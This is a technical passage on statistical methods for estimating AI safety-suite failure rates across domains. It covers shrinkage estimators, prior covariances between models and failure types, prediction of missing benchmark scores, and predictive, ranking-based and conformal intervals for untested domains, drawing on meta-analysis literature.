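Suites are rarely equal in size, so each has its own sampling variance, Vᵢ = 1/nᵢ, and estimates from small suites move further toward the pooled mean than those from large ones. This can change which domain looks worst. Efron and Morris estimated how common toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, was in 36 cities in El Salvador after allowing for age. The city with the highest observed rate was 29% above expectation, with a standard error of 30 points. The next was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points. Shrinkage reduced the two estimates to 3.5% and 19%, reversing their order. An evaluator who ranks domains by observed failure rate may likewise rank those with the smallest suites as the worst.

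With unequal variances, the evaluator has to estimate A itself. *In-season prediction of batting averages* compares two ways of doing so. Both estimate the pooled mean as a weighted average in which suite i has weight 1/(Â + Vᵢ). The method of moments then takes the scatter that sampling error doesn't explain:

Â = [Σ(zᵢ − m̂)² − ((k − 1)/k) ΣVᵢ]/(k − 1),

or zero if this is negative. Since Â and m̂ depend on each other, the analyst starts with the plain average and repeats the calculation, though one round is often enough. Maximum likelihood looks for the value of A under which the observed results are most probable, which is normally the solution of

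Σ(zᵢ − m̂)²/(Â + Vᵢ)² = Σ1/(Â + Vᵢ).

For the ten equal suites, the method of moments gives an A of 0.024 and maximum likelihood gives 0.021. The corresponding shrinkage factors, V/(V + A), are 0.17 and 0.19, compared with 0.13 from the James–Stein formula. The estimate for suite 10 would be 12.9% or 12.6% instead of 13.5%. With so few suites, the choice of estimator changes the result by almost a percentage point.

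The choice of method can matter much more when sample sizes differ. Lawrence Brown's *In-season prediction of batting averages* used the first half of the 2005 season to predict the second, with 567 batters who had from 11 to several hundred at-bats. The table gives each method's estimated squared error as a fraction of the error from using a player's own first-half average.

| Method | All batters | Non-pitchers | Pitchers |
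|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group mean for everyone | 0.852 | 0.378 | 0.127 |
| Shrinkage, A by moments | 0.593 | 0.387 | 0.129 |
| Shrinkage, A by likelihood | 0.902 | 0.398 | 0.117 |
| James–Stein | 0.525 | 0.359 | 0.164 |

In the full group, estimating A by maximum likelihood lost almost all the benefit of shrinkage. The two-level model assumes that sample size and ability are uncorrelated, but better hitters get more at-bats. Maximum likelihood gives the most weight to players with many at-bats, whose averages were close together, so it underestimated A and shrank every player's estimate too much. The method of moments weights players more evenly and was less affected.

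An evaluator could easily create the same problem by writing more prompts for domains where trouble seems likely. Suite size would then be related to the failure rate, and an estimate of A dominated by the largest suites could be badly wrong for the others. Comparing the two estimates of A is an easy way to check for this.

Pitchers bat rarely and badly, and analyzing them separately from the other players made the choice of method matter far less. Within each group, predicting the group mean for everyone did about as well as the shrinkage methods. Brown's simulations suggest that the small differences between methods for non-pitchers might not recur in another season, though using each player's own average was clearly worst.

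### Tests on language models

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of shrinkage on language models in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. They measured the accuracy of four small open models, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-2b, on benchmarks that they divided into 40 to more than 200 subgroups by topic, task or similarity of wording. They repeatedly drew small samples, in which some subgroups had only about ten questions, and compared three estimates of each subgroup's accuracy with its accuracy on the full dataset. The estimates were the subgroup's own average in the sample, a regression prediction based on other subgroups, and an empirical Bayes estimate that shrank the average toward the prediction.

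On multiple-choice questions, the mean squared error of the empirical Bayes estimates was on average 30% lower than that of the subgroup averages and 20% lower than that of the regression. When every subgroup had the same number of questions, the median reduction relative to the subgroup averages fell only from 19% with 10 questions each to 14% with 50.

The regression could use the text of the questions, but its predictions differed mainly between models and barely between tasks for the same model. The method therefore shrank each subgroup toward a value close to the model's overall average. This means the result supports ordinary pooling toward a mean more directly than the regression's complexity would suggest.

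The exception was a set of text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, where the mean squared error was 0.0016 with shrinkage and 0.0010 without it. Fogliato and colleagues describe the two as close, but the error with shrinkage is 60% higher. Most BIG-bench subgroups were large, so their own averages were already precise and shrinkage had little noise to remove. It also moved those averages toward the predictions of a regression that was very inaccurate, with an error of 0.0195. The James–Stein theorem doesn't rule out such a loss, because this method estimates the sampling variances and fits a separate target for each subgroup.

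The 95% intervals around the shrunk estimates were about 20% narrower than the ordinary ones, and on most datasets they contained the true value more than 90% of the time. The ordinary intervals reached the full 95%, so part of the narrowing came from lower coverage. The method also guarantees coverage only on average over all subgroups, so coverage could be well below 95% in one subgroup if it was higher in others. Fogliato and colleagues advise against minimising average error when only some of the subgroups matter. That advice applies to an evaluator worried about one dangerous domain, which is where a shrunk estimate might seem most attractive.

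These experiments tested accuracy on ordinary questions, where wrong answers are common. They don't show that the same gains would carry over to a safety suite with two failures in 200 prompts.

Shrinkage barely changed forecast accuracy in a more recent test. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had GPT-5.1 use web search to estimate the probabilities of future events. For each of 1,587 test questions, they generated a cluster of about six related ones and shrank every forecast toward the cluster's mean, using ten runs per question to estimate the sampling variance. They scored the forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't).

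James–Stein shrinkage improved the score by 0.88%. Allowing a different variance for each question raised the improvement to 1.64%, while shrinking on the log-odds scale made the score 2.31% worse. Simply averaging the ten runs improved the score by 6.57%.

The clusters were poor candidates for pooling. Each included the original question's complement, so a 90% forecast that an event would happen could be in the same cluster as a 10% forecast that it would not. Other questions covered alternative outcomes or stricter and looser versions of the same event. The probabilities in a cluster differ by construction, so their mean is not a sensible guess for any of them, as in the example of foreign and domestic cars. The rule can shrink widely scattered forecasts less, but it cannot find a better target.

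There was also little for shrinkage to correct. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine-tenths of the variance between runs, so the 6.57% gain implies that this variance made up only about 7% of the original Brier score. The rest came from the uncertainty of the events and from errors that the forecaster repeated on every run. Test suites can also have repeated errors, such as a grader's consistent mistakes, and shrinkage does not remove them because they bias the pooled mean too.

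## Estimating a prior covariance across failure types and models

A suite often yields more than one failure rate. A grader may score the same outputs for both harmful answers and needless refusals, or the evaluator may have run the suite on an older model as well as the new one. If these rates rise and fall together across domains, each carries information about the others, and shrinking them separately discards that information.

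The two-level model extends to this case with the same symbols. Suppose each domain has d rates, expressed as log-odds. Then μᵢ is a list of the d true values for domain i, zᵢ is the list of observed values, and

μᵢ ~ N(m, Σ)

zᵢ | μᵢ ~ N(μᵢ, Vᵢ).

The list m contains the d pooled means. Σ, the prior covariance, is a d × d matrix. Each diagonal entry is the between-domain variance A of one rate. Each off-diagonal entry is a covariance, which equals the correlation between two rates multiplied by their standard deviations. Vᵢ is the corresponding matrix for sampling error. Bayes' rule now gives

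estimate of μᵢ = m + Σ(Σ + Vᵢ)⁻¹(zᵢ − m),

where ⁻¹ denotes a matrix inverse. With a single rate, Σ(Σ + Vᵢ)⁻¹ reduces to A/(A + V), the 1 − B of the ordinary rule. With several, each estimate is its pooled mean plus a weighted sum of all d deviations, including those of the other rates.

Suppose an old and a new model each have a between-domain standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. In one domain, the new model's small suite has a sampling variance of 0.5 (about 2 failures in 200), and the old model's larger suite has a sampling variance of 0.05 (about 20 in 1,000). Ordinary shrinkage would keep 0.67 of the new model's deviation from its mean. The joint estimate adds 0.44 of the new model's deviation to 0.43 of the old model's, and the expected squared error falls from 0.33 to 0.22. If the new model's result is average but the old model did badly in that domain, the new model's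 estimated failure rate is above average.

Covariances can also be negative. A model that refuses readily in a domain will probably give fewer harmful answers and more needless refusals there, so a high refusal rate would lower the estimate for harmful answers.

Medical statisticians use the same structure for drugs tested in several groups of patients. Cao, Mozgunov and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials*, model a drug's toxicity and its benefit together. They simulated trials with six groups of 12 to 24 patients. When both effects varied widely between groups and had a correlation of −0.94, modelling the correlation raised the chance of correctly recommending the drug by about 5% on average. When both effects were similar across groups, the correlation had almost no influence on how much information the groups shared, because pooling toward the mean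 already provided most of that sharing.

### Separating true covariance from sampling error

The covariance matrix of the observed rates, S, includes sampling error. Its expected value is Σ plus the average sampling covariance V̄, so the simplest estimate is

Σ̂ = S − V̄.

V̄ needs off-diagonal entries whenever two rates come from the same prompts. If two models each fail 8 of the same 200 prompts, and they share 6 of those failures, their sampling errors have a correlation of about 0.74. An analyst who leaves out the off-diagonal entries will mistake an unlucky draw of hard prompts for evidence that the two models' true rates move together. To estimate the missing entry, the analyst only needs to count the prompts that both models fail.

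Subtracting the sampling variance can produce an impossible covariance matrix. Suppose the observed log-odds of two models have variances of 0.9 and 0.8 and a covariance of 0.7, and each has a sampling variance of 0.4. Subtracting leaves variances of 0.5 and 0.4 with the same covariance, which implies a correlation of 1.57. The difference between the two models' true log-odds would have a variance of 0.5 + 0.4 − 1.4 = −0.5. The usual way to detect this problem is to check for negative eigenvalues, such as the −0.25 here, because each eigenvalue is the variance of a weighted combination of the log-odds.

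Truncation replaces negative eigenvalues with zero, just as the one-rate method replaces a negative estimate of A with zero. The resulting matrix is valid but may not be realistic. In this example the correlation becomes 1, so the old model's true rate would exactly determine the new model's.

Another repair is to shrink the covariance matrix itself toward a simple form:

(1 − α)Σ̂ + αv̄I,

where v̄ is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and α is between 0 and 1. This pulls every correlation toward zero. With α = 0.5, the correlation of 1 in the truncated example falls to 0.5. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, tried an α of 0.3 while using a normal model of this kind to predict language models' benchmark scores from one another. On a complete table with thousands of models, the share of variance explained, R², fell from 0.92 to 0.88. On a small table with many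 gaps it rose from 0.05 to 0.15, although a change of that size could easily be chance.

A low-rank model assumes that a few hidden factors, such as how hard a domain is for any AI model, produce all the covariances. The covariance matrix is then Σ = LLᵀ + D, where L has one column per factor and D contains the variance specific to each rate. With ten rates and one factor, the analyst estimates 20 numbers instead of 55.

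### When there are too few domains

An unrestricted Σ for d rates has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 3 for two rates, 15 for five and 55 for ten. Ten domains with ten rates each provide only 100 observed values from which to estimate the 55 entries and the ten pooled means.

When the number of rates, d, is at least the number of domains, k, the simple estimate Σ̂ = S − V̄ is never a valid covariance matrix. S has at most k − 1 positive eigenvalues, and the rest are zero. Subtracting V̄ makes the estimate negative in the directions where S is zero, so Σ̂ has at least d − k + 1 negative eigenvalues.

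Even a single correlation is hard to estimate from ten domains. If the observed correlation is 0.8, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.95, even assuming the suites have no sampling error. With fifty domains, it would run from 0.67 to 0.88. Cao and colleagues set some of the correlations in their model to zero because small trials provide so little information about them.

A fitted covariance can also look far more informative than it is. Smola treats models as the repeated cases and benchmarks as the variables. One table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks had only a third of its scores, so about 1,400 scores had to determine 1,225 covariance entries. According to the fitted matrix, five chosen benchmarks should have explained 76% of the variance in the others. On held-out models, R² was −0.085, slightly worse than predicting each benchmark's average. Gaps in the held-out models' own scores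 accounted for only about a fifth of the shortfall. On a complete table of 5,452 models and the 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU, the expected and actual R² were 0.921 and 0.920.

### Conditioning on an older model

The covariance is most useful for a new domain when someone has already measured an older model there. That measurement might come from the older model's live use, or from an expensive expert-graded test that nobody has repeated. The new model has no data in the domain, so the matrix formula reduces to a regression on the old model's rate. If x is the old model's true log-odds of failure in the domain, the new model's log-odds have

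mean = m_new + ρ(s_new/s_old)(x − m_old)

variance = s_new²(1 − ρ²),

where s is each model's between-domain standard deviation and ρ is the correlation between them. General improvement from one model to the next does not bias this forecast, because m_new comes from the new model's own suites.

Suppose both models have a pooled rate of 2% (−3.89 in log-odds) and a between-domain standard deviation of 1.0 in log-odds. Without the old model's result, the 95% range for the new model is −3.89 ± 1.96, or 0.3% to 12.7%. If the correlation is 0.8 and the old model's rate in the new domain was 2%, equal to its pooled rate, the standard deviation falls to √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6 and the range narrows to 0.6% to 6.2%.

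| Correlation | Remaining standard deviation | Range if the old model failed 2% | Range if the old model failed 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.3%–12.7% | 0.3%–12.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.4%–10.0% | 0.9%–20.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.6%–6.2% | 2.4%–20.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 1.1%–3.6% | 5.2%–15.8% |

These ranges assume that the means, spreads and correlation are known. But an evaluator who estimated the correlation from ten domains could not rule out either 0.5 or 0.95, and those two values give very different forecasts.

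The table also assumes that the old model's rate is exact. If it came from 4 failures in 200 prompts, its sampling variance would be about 0.26. Adding that to the old model's between-domain variance in the regression widens the 0.6%–6.2% range to 0.5%–7.4%. Smola makes the same correction for benchmarks that a model has only partly completed.

### Predicting missing benchmark scores

Two studies from 2026 test how well shared structure predicts unmeasured scores. The larger, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), uses public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with only 23% of the possible scores available. Its method, BenchPress, converts percentage scores to log-odds and standardises each benchmark. It then predicts each missing score from an average for the model, an average for the benchmark and a correction based on two hidden factors. The first factor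 closely tracks general capability. Two factors predicted held-out scores better than any other number of factors.

With half of each model's scores hidden, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. Predicting each benchmark's average across the other models gave an error of 10.0 points. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress had a median error of 4.4 points.

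In a harder test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos simulated the release of each of 27 models. They fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and predicted the rest. The table shows the median error in points for all 27 models and for four of them.

| Model | Public scores | 1 revealed | 5 revealed | 10 revealed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
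| Median of all 27 | – | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

The improvement from five to ten revealed scores is partly an artefact, because the calculation counts each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores, so with ten revealed, the median of the 21 errors is the smallest error among the eleven hidden scores. For the three models with the most scores, where this matters least, going from five to ten reduced the error by only 0.5 to 1.3 points.

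Some errors are also much larger than the median. Across the held-out scores, BenchPress's 90% intervals were about 27 points wide. That may be good enough for deciding whether an expensive benchmark is worth running, but it is little help in estimating a failure rate near 2%, where even a 4.8-point error is more than twice the rate itself.

Another experiment is closer to the case where only other models have results in a domain. It varied how many models' scores BenchPress could use on each of 23 well-covered benchmarks. With five models, the 80% interval for another model was about 32 points wide. It narrowed to 25 points with ten models, but only to 23 with twenty.

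Predictions were worse for weaker models and for benchmarks with widely spread scores, few tested models or no closely correlated benchmark. Removing all the other benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, had no detectable effect. This is evidence against Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' decision to share information only within a broad field, at least for capability scores.

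Smola used 11 score tables to study which few benchmarks best predict the others. Five well-chosen benchmarks gave an R² of 0.92 on the MMLU subjects, 0.77 on a set of text-embedding tasks and 0.61 on 114 benchmarks merged from nine leaderboards. Smola then held out whole groups of related benchmarks, so that none of the five could come from the group being predicted, and R² fell to 0.90, 0.67 and 0.28. An unfamiliar kind of domain is more like a held-out group than a single missing score, and in the most varied table the other benchmarks predicted such groups poorly.

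The small table on which Smola's covariance estimate failed came from an earlier version of the BenchPress data. A low-rank method reached an R² of only 0.18 on that table, so limiting the number of factors does not fully explain why BenchPress did better. The tests also differed. BenchPress usually had more of each model's scores to work from, and its median error does not depend on the size of the worst misses, whereas R² gives them the most weight.

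### From capability scores to safety failures

Neither study supports a correlation of 0.8 for the calculation above. Both subtract each benchmark's average before measuring correlations, so they measure whether models that are strong on one benchmark are also strong on another. The calculation depends instead on whether domains that are hard for the old model are also hard for the new one. The studies' correlations can be high because their data mix very weak and very strong models, even if two successive models fail in different domains.

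Capability scores also have a common cause that safety failures may lack. A stronger model tends to do better on mathematics, coding and science together. Whether a model gives harmful answers depends more on what its developer trained it to refuse, which the developer can change in one domain without affecting others. Greater capability can also raise the rate of harmful answers, if a weaker model's attempts were too poor to count as harmful.

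There is little direct evidence, but it supports the same conclusion. For each benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the other benchmark that correlated with it most strongly. The median of these correlations was 0.97. The lowest was 0.62, for a safety suite whose closest match was a coding test. One suite cannot establish a pattern, and many of the high values are inflated because each is the largest of up to 132 candidates and some pairs share as few as five models.

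A correlation estimated from past models may also fail for the next one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions for the newest third of their models were worse when they fitted BenchPress to the oldest third instead of the middle third. Smola fitted covariances to older models and predicted newer ones in several tables. Much of the apparent accuracy on HELM Lite, a general-purpose set of benchmarks, came from tracking the newer models' generally higher scores. R² was 0.72, but it fell to 0.37 when measured against the newer models' own average. On data from the research group Epoch AI, split at January 2025, the same adjustment lowered R² from 0.64 to −0.96. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, accuracy did not decline for newer models before adjustment, so the loss isn't inevitable.

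Safety failure rates can also change between models because developers try to fix the failures they find. If the old model failed 10% of the time in some domain, the calculation with a correlation of 0.8 predicts about 7% for its successor. But if the developer trained the successor on those failures, the rate might be only 1%. A new ability, such as operating a web browser, could cause failures in a domain where the old model had almost none.

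## Predicting the failure rate of a domain with no data

An older model's results in a new domain can shift the forecast for its successor. Often no model has results there, and the evaluator must rely on results from other domains. The shrinkage rule still gives an estimate in this case. As a suite's size falls toward zero, its sampling variance V grows without limit and the shrinkage factor V/(V + A) approaches 1, so the estimate for a domain with no data is the pooled mean.

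Every new domain therefore gets the same estimate. In the ten-suite example, it is 3.4% for both property contracts and veterinary questions. The useful information is how far the true rate could be from that figure.

Most research on this problem comes from meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies. A study there corresponds to a domain here: each study has its own true effect, and the aim is to predict the effect in a new one. van Aert, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Study specific prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, give the variance of the error in a shrunk estimate. In the notation used here it is

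B × A + B² × SE²,

where SE is the standard error of the pooled mean. For one of the ten tested domains, the method of moments gives a B of 0.17, and the standard error of the shrunk estimate is 0.065 on the arcsine scale. For a new domain B is 1, the variance is A + SE², and the standard error is 0.165, about two and a half times as large.

### The average over domains and the rate in the next one

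An evaluator can put two intervals around the pooled mean. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the mean, and it narrows as the evaluator adds prompts and domains. A predictive interval describes where the failure rate in a single new domain could lie. More data can't make an accurate predictive interval narrower than the spread between domains.

A medical example shows how much wider a predictive interval for a new population can be than a confidence interval for the average. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, reanalysed seven trials of the antidepressant vortioxetine. On average, the drug lowered scores on a 60-point depression scale by 3.6 points more than a placebo did, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 5.0. The widest of their 95% predictive intervals for a new, similar population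 ran from an 8.1-point improvement to a 0.9-point worsening, so a benefit in that population was uncertain even though the average benefit was clear.

This is common in medicine. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) cites a survey of Cochrane meta-analyses whose confidence intervals excluded zero effect. In about 70% of them, the predictive interval included zero effect or an effect in the opposite direction.

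### The interval used in meta-analysis

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed the interval that most analysts now use:

m̂ ± t(k − 2) × √(Â + SE²).

m̂ is the pooled mean of k tested domains, and Â is the estimated between-domain variance. SE² is the variance of the pooled mean, which is (Â + V)/k when the suites are equal in size. Â and SE² add because the new domain's distance from the true mean is independent of the error in estimating that mean.

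The multiplier t(k − 2) comes from Student's t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. For a 95% interval, it is 2.31 with ten domains and falls toward 1.96, the normal value, as the number of domains grows. Jackson and White (2018), in *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*, show that 1.96 would be correct if A and the sampling variances were known. They call the switch to the t-distribution an "ad hoc modification" to allow for the uncertainty in Â. Kronthaler and Held explain that k − 2 is used because the mean and the variance are both estimated, but note that others have proposed different values.

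*Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* applies the same formula to a prediction model's performance in a new but similar study, which is close to the evaluator's problem.

### The interval for the ten suites

The ten suites have a pooled mean of 0.372, an Â of 0.024 and an SE² of 0.0029. The square root of the summed variances is 0.165. Multiplying it by 2.31 gives 0.380, so the interval runs from −0.008 to 0.752. Arcsine values can't be negative, so the lower end becomes 0. Converting back to failure rates gives a predictive interval from 0 to 13.5%.

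Most of that width comes from Â. With Â alone and a multiplier of 1.96, the upper limit would be 11.0%. Including the error in the mean raises it to 11.6%, and replacing 1.96 with the multiplier from the t-distribution raises it to 13.5%.

The next table shows how the two intervals would change with more data, if the pooled mean and Â stayed the same.

| Data | 95% confidence interval for the mean | 95% predictive interval |
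|---|---:|---:|
| 10 suites of 200 prompts | 1.5%–6.0% | 0%–13.5% |
| 10 suites of 20,000 prompts | 1.7%–5.7% | 0%–13.4% |
| 100 suites of 200 prompts | 2.8%–4.1% | 0.1%–11.2% |
| Unlimited suites and prompts | 3.4% | 0.1%–11.0% |

Testing a hundred times as many prompts in the same ten domains lowers the upper predictive limit by only a tenth of a percentage point. It also barely narrows the confidence interval, because the variance of the mean can't fall below A/k. Testing ten times as many domains instead helps far more and takes only a tenth as many prompts.

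The 13.5% upper limit is below the highest observed rate, suite 10's 15.5%. Both figures can be right because the interval describes true rates, while suite 10's observed rate includes sampling error and is only 0.8 standard errors above the limit on the arcsine scale. The highest of ten random draws will also exceed the distribution's 97.5th percentile about 22% of the time. Still, an evaluator would find it hard to defend 13.5% as a safe upper limit when one of only ten tested domains appeared to exceed it. Suite 10 is also the main reason the interval is so wide.

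The centre of 3.4% describes a typical domain: under the normal model, half of all domains have higher rates. The expected rate in a new domain is 4.0%, because equal distances on the arcsine scale correspond to larger changes in the failure rate as the rate rises. A domain one standard deviation above the centre has a rate of 6.8%, more than three points higher. A domain one standard deviation below has a rate of 1.2%, only about two points lower. The exact average under the model is

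(1 − e^(−A/2) × cos m)/2,

where m is in radians. An evaluator predicting the number of failures in a new domain should use the 4.0%.

### The error from treating A as known

The formula uses Â as if it were the true between-domain variance A, but an estimate from ten domains could be far off. If the two-level model holds, S/(V + A) follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where S is the sum of squared deviations from the mean. For the ten suites, this gives a 95% confidence interval for A from 0.009 to 0.092. About 95% of domains would have failure rates between 0.9% and 7.5% if A were 0.009, and the upper end of that range would rise to about 22% if A were 0.092.

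Overestimating A can raise an interval's coverage from 95% to at most 100%, but underestimating A can lower it much more. Intervals that ignore the uncertainty in A therefore contain the new rate less than 95% of the time on average.

Full Bayes avoids the problem. The analyst repeatedly draws a plausible pair of values for m and A, then draws a new domain's rate from the normal distribution with that mean and variance. The middle 95% of the simulated rates is the predictive interval. Higgins and colleagues conclude that this approach has the advantage of "naturally allowing for full uncertainty, especially for prediction", though the results can be sensitive to the prior.

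Past data can supply the prior. *Predictive distributions were developed for the extent of heterogeneity in meta-analyses* uses earlier medical meta-analyses to predict the between-study variance in a future one. Its general prediction has a median of 0.03 and a 95% range from 0.0002 to 5.16. The upper end is more than 25,000 times the lower, so even a large archive may leave A very uncertain in a particular case. An evaluator could build a similar prior from earlier models' suite results, if those suites divided use into domains of similar breadth.

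Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, draw values of A without a prior. When the suites are equal in size, their method has three steps:

1. Draw a value W from the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom and set A to S/W − V, or to zero if that is negative.
2. Draw a mean from a normal distribution centred on the pooled mean, with variance (A + V)/k.
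3. Draw the new domain's value from a normal distribution with that mean and variance A.

Repeating the steps thousands of times gives the interval. For the ten suites, the upper limit is about 13.6%, almost the same as with the simple formula. The two results are close here because the suites are equal in size and Â is almost five times V. They can be much further apart when A is small or the suites differ in size.

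### How often these intervals are right

Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta-analysis*, measured the coverage of the standard interval by simulation. For each setting, they generated 10,000 meta-analyses from a normal model, calculated a 95% interval from each, and checked whether it contained the true effect in a newly drawn study. The table gives the percentage of intervals that did, for studies of equal size.

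| Between-study variance relative to sampling variance | 3 studies | 5 studies | 7 studies | 10 studies | 100 studies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 times as large | 99.6 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| Equal | 100 | 92.8 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 94.9 |
| Half as large | 100 | 95.0 | 89.6 | 87.2 | 94.5 |
| One-tenth as large | 100 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 93.9 | 91.5 |

With three studies, the t multiplier is 12.7, so the intervals are too wide to be informative. With five or more, coverage is close to 95% if the between-study variance is much larger than the sampling variance. Coverage is as low as 87% with ten studies when the between-study variance is half the sampling variance. One reason, according to Mátrai and colleagues, is that the between-study variance is then often estimated as zero, which shrinks the interval to little more than an interval for the mean. In one of their low-variance settings,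 a cluster of intervals covered only about 40% of the true effects even with 30 studies.

The example's ratio of almost five is between the first two rows, the more favourable part of the table. Suites of unequal size would make coverage worse. When Partlett and Riley made one of ten studies ten times as large as the others, coverage in the third row fell from 87.2% to 84.8%. In other settings, mixing large and small studies made the intervals too wide.

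Methods that allow for uncertainty in A do better. Noma and Schwarzer simulated meta-analyses of 4 to 20 studies of unequal precision. Coverage of the standard interval and its close variants fell well short of 95%, especially with five studies. The three-step method's coverage was generally close to 95% or somewhat above it, with modestly wider intervals. Kronthaler and Held likewise found that their intervals usually reached 95% coverage with more than three studies if they allowed for uncertainty in A, and usually fell short if they didn't.

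All these figures are averages over many repeated analyses. An evaluator has only one interval, from one set of suites, and it may contain far more or far less than 95% of new domains. Mátrai and colleagues studied how this share varies between intervals. With five studies and large differences between them, intervals from an earlier method, which also draws values of A, covered close to 95% of the true effects on average. But about 60% of the intervals covered more than 99%, and a few covered only 20% to 60%.

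The problem remains with ten domains, even if the evaluator knows their rates exactly. In nine out of ten repetitions, the estimate of A would be between 0.37 and 1.88 times the true value. The standard interval would then cover between about 86% and 99.9% of new domains, ignoring any error in its centre.

Researchers disagree about how many studies a predictive interval needs. Partlett and Riley found the standard interval reasonable with five studies of equal size and large enough differences between them. Mátrai and colleagues advise against any predictive interval with fewer than 15 studies, and recommend at least 30 when sampling error accounts for more than half of the observed variance. The ten suites meet the first standard but not the second. The stricter advice is better suited to deciding whether to release a model, because the evaluator makes that decision once, using one interval.

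Mátrai and colleagues mention a tolerance interval as an alternative. With a chosen level of confidence, the one interval calculated contains at least a chosen share of new domains. To cover at least 95% of domains with 95% confidence, the multiplier for ten observations is 3.38, from standard normal tables. Applying it to the standard deviation of the ten results gives an upper limit of about 21%, which is cautious because that standard deviation includes sampling error.

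### Dropping the normal distribution

Every interval so far relies on the assumption that true rates are normally distributed on the arcsine scale. Jackson and White expect predictive intervals to be more sensitive to this assumption than estimates of the mean or its confidence interval. Distributions with the same variance can have very different tails. Jackson and White also point out that nobody can test the assumption for a hypothetical new study.

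Mátrai and colleagues found that moderately skewed distributions barely changed average coverage. But the largest skewness they tried was 0.99, and the arcsine values of the ten suites have a sample skewness of about 1.8. Average coverage also doesn't show which side of the interval the misses are on, which matters for safety. A symmetric interval around a skewed distribution might contain 95% of new domains while nearly all the misses are above its upper limit.

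A simple ranking argument avoids the normal distribution. Suppose the evaluator knows the failure rates of k domains and the new domain is exchangeable with them. Each of the k + 1 domains is then equally likely to have the highest rate, so the new domain exceeds the worst one tested with a probability of at most

1/(k + 1).

With ten domains this is 9.1%. Getting it down to 5% takes 19 domains, and getting it down to 1% takes 99. The number of prompts doesn't appear in the formula.

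The same argument works for other ranks. The probability that a new domain's rate exceeds the second-highest of ten known rates is at most 2/11, or 18%. In the example, the second-highest observed rate is 5.0%, and the normal model gives a probability of about 32% of exceeding it. Fitting suite 10 widens the whole normal distribution, so the model predicts too many domains with rates somewhat above 5%.

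The ranking bound does not limit how far a new domain's failure rate could exceed that of the worst tested domain. Like the coverage figures, it is also an average over repeated samples of domains. With 19 domains, there is a 38% chance that more than 5% of all domains are worse than the worst one tested. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that no more than 5% are worse needs to test 59 domains, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

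The evaluator also doesn't know the true rates, but can predict an observed rate instead. If the suites are equal in size and the evaluator builds them the same way, a 200-prompt suite in an eleventh domain would record more than 31 failures with a probability of at most 1/11. This bound doesn't require known rates or a normal distribution. To predict the true effect in a new study, *Meta-Analysis with Untrusted Data* (2024) calculates an interval from the noisy effects, then widens it at both ends to allow for the noise. If the noise stays within the assumed range with probability 1 − δ and the interval for known effects has coverage 1 − α, the widened interval has coverage of at least (1 − δ)(1 − α).

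### Hierarchical conformal prediction

Conformal prediction extends the ranking argument to many kinds of data. Its prediction set includes every possible value except those that would be more unusual than nearly all the values already seen. The standard method assumes that all observations are exchangeable. This assumption fails when observations come in groups, because two prompts from the same domain tend to have more similar results than two from different domains.

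*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) proposes several ways to predict an observation from a new group. The simplest draws one observation at random from each group. These draws are exchangeable with the new observation, so the ranking argument applies, but the method discards most of the data. A two-sided 95% interval needs at least 39 groups, because it must allow for values that are too low or too high. Another method, double conformal, calculates an interval inside each group and then combines the intervals. It needs at least 79 groups, with at least 79 observations in each.

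In *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) developed hierarchical conformal prediction, which uses all the observations. With k groups, it gives each a total weight of 1/(k + 1), divided equally among that group's observations. A suite of 2,000 prompts has the same total weight as a suite of 20. The method assigns the remaining 1/(k + 1), which represents the unseen group, to an infinitely extreme value. Coverage is at least 1 − α for any distribution, and at most 1 − α + 2/(k + 1) if no two groups produce tied scores.

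Lee and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with a target coverage of 80%. They used half of the groups to fit a regression and the other half to set the width of the interval.

| Method | 20 groups of 2 | 100 groups of 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of the groups' distributions | 76.6% | 79.5% |
| Double conformal | 89.4% | 96.3% |
| One draw per group | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| Hierarchical conformal prediction | 85.5% | 81.3% |

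Hierarchical conformal prediction was too conservative with few groups, because the weight at infinity was large. Drawing once per group came closest to the target in the smaller setting, but its results varied more between samples.

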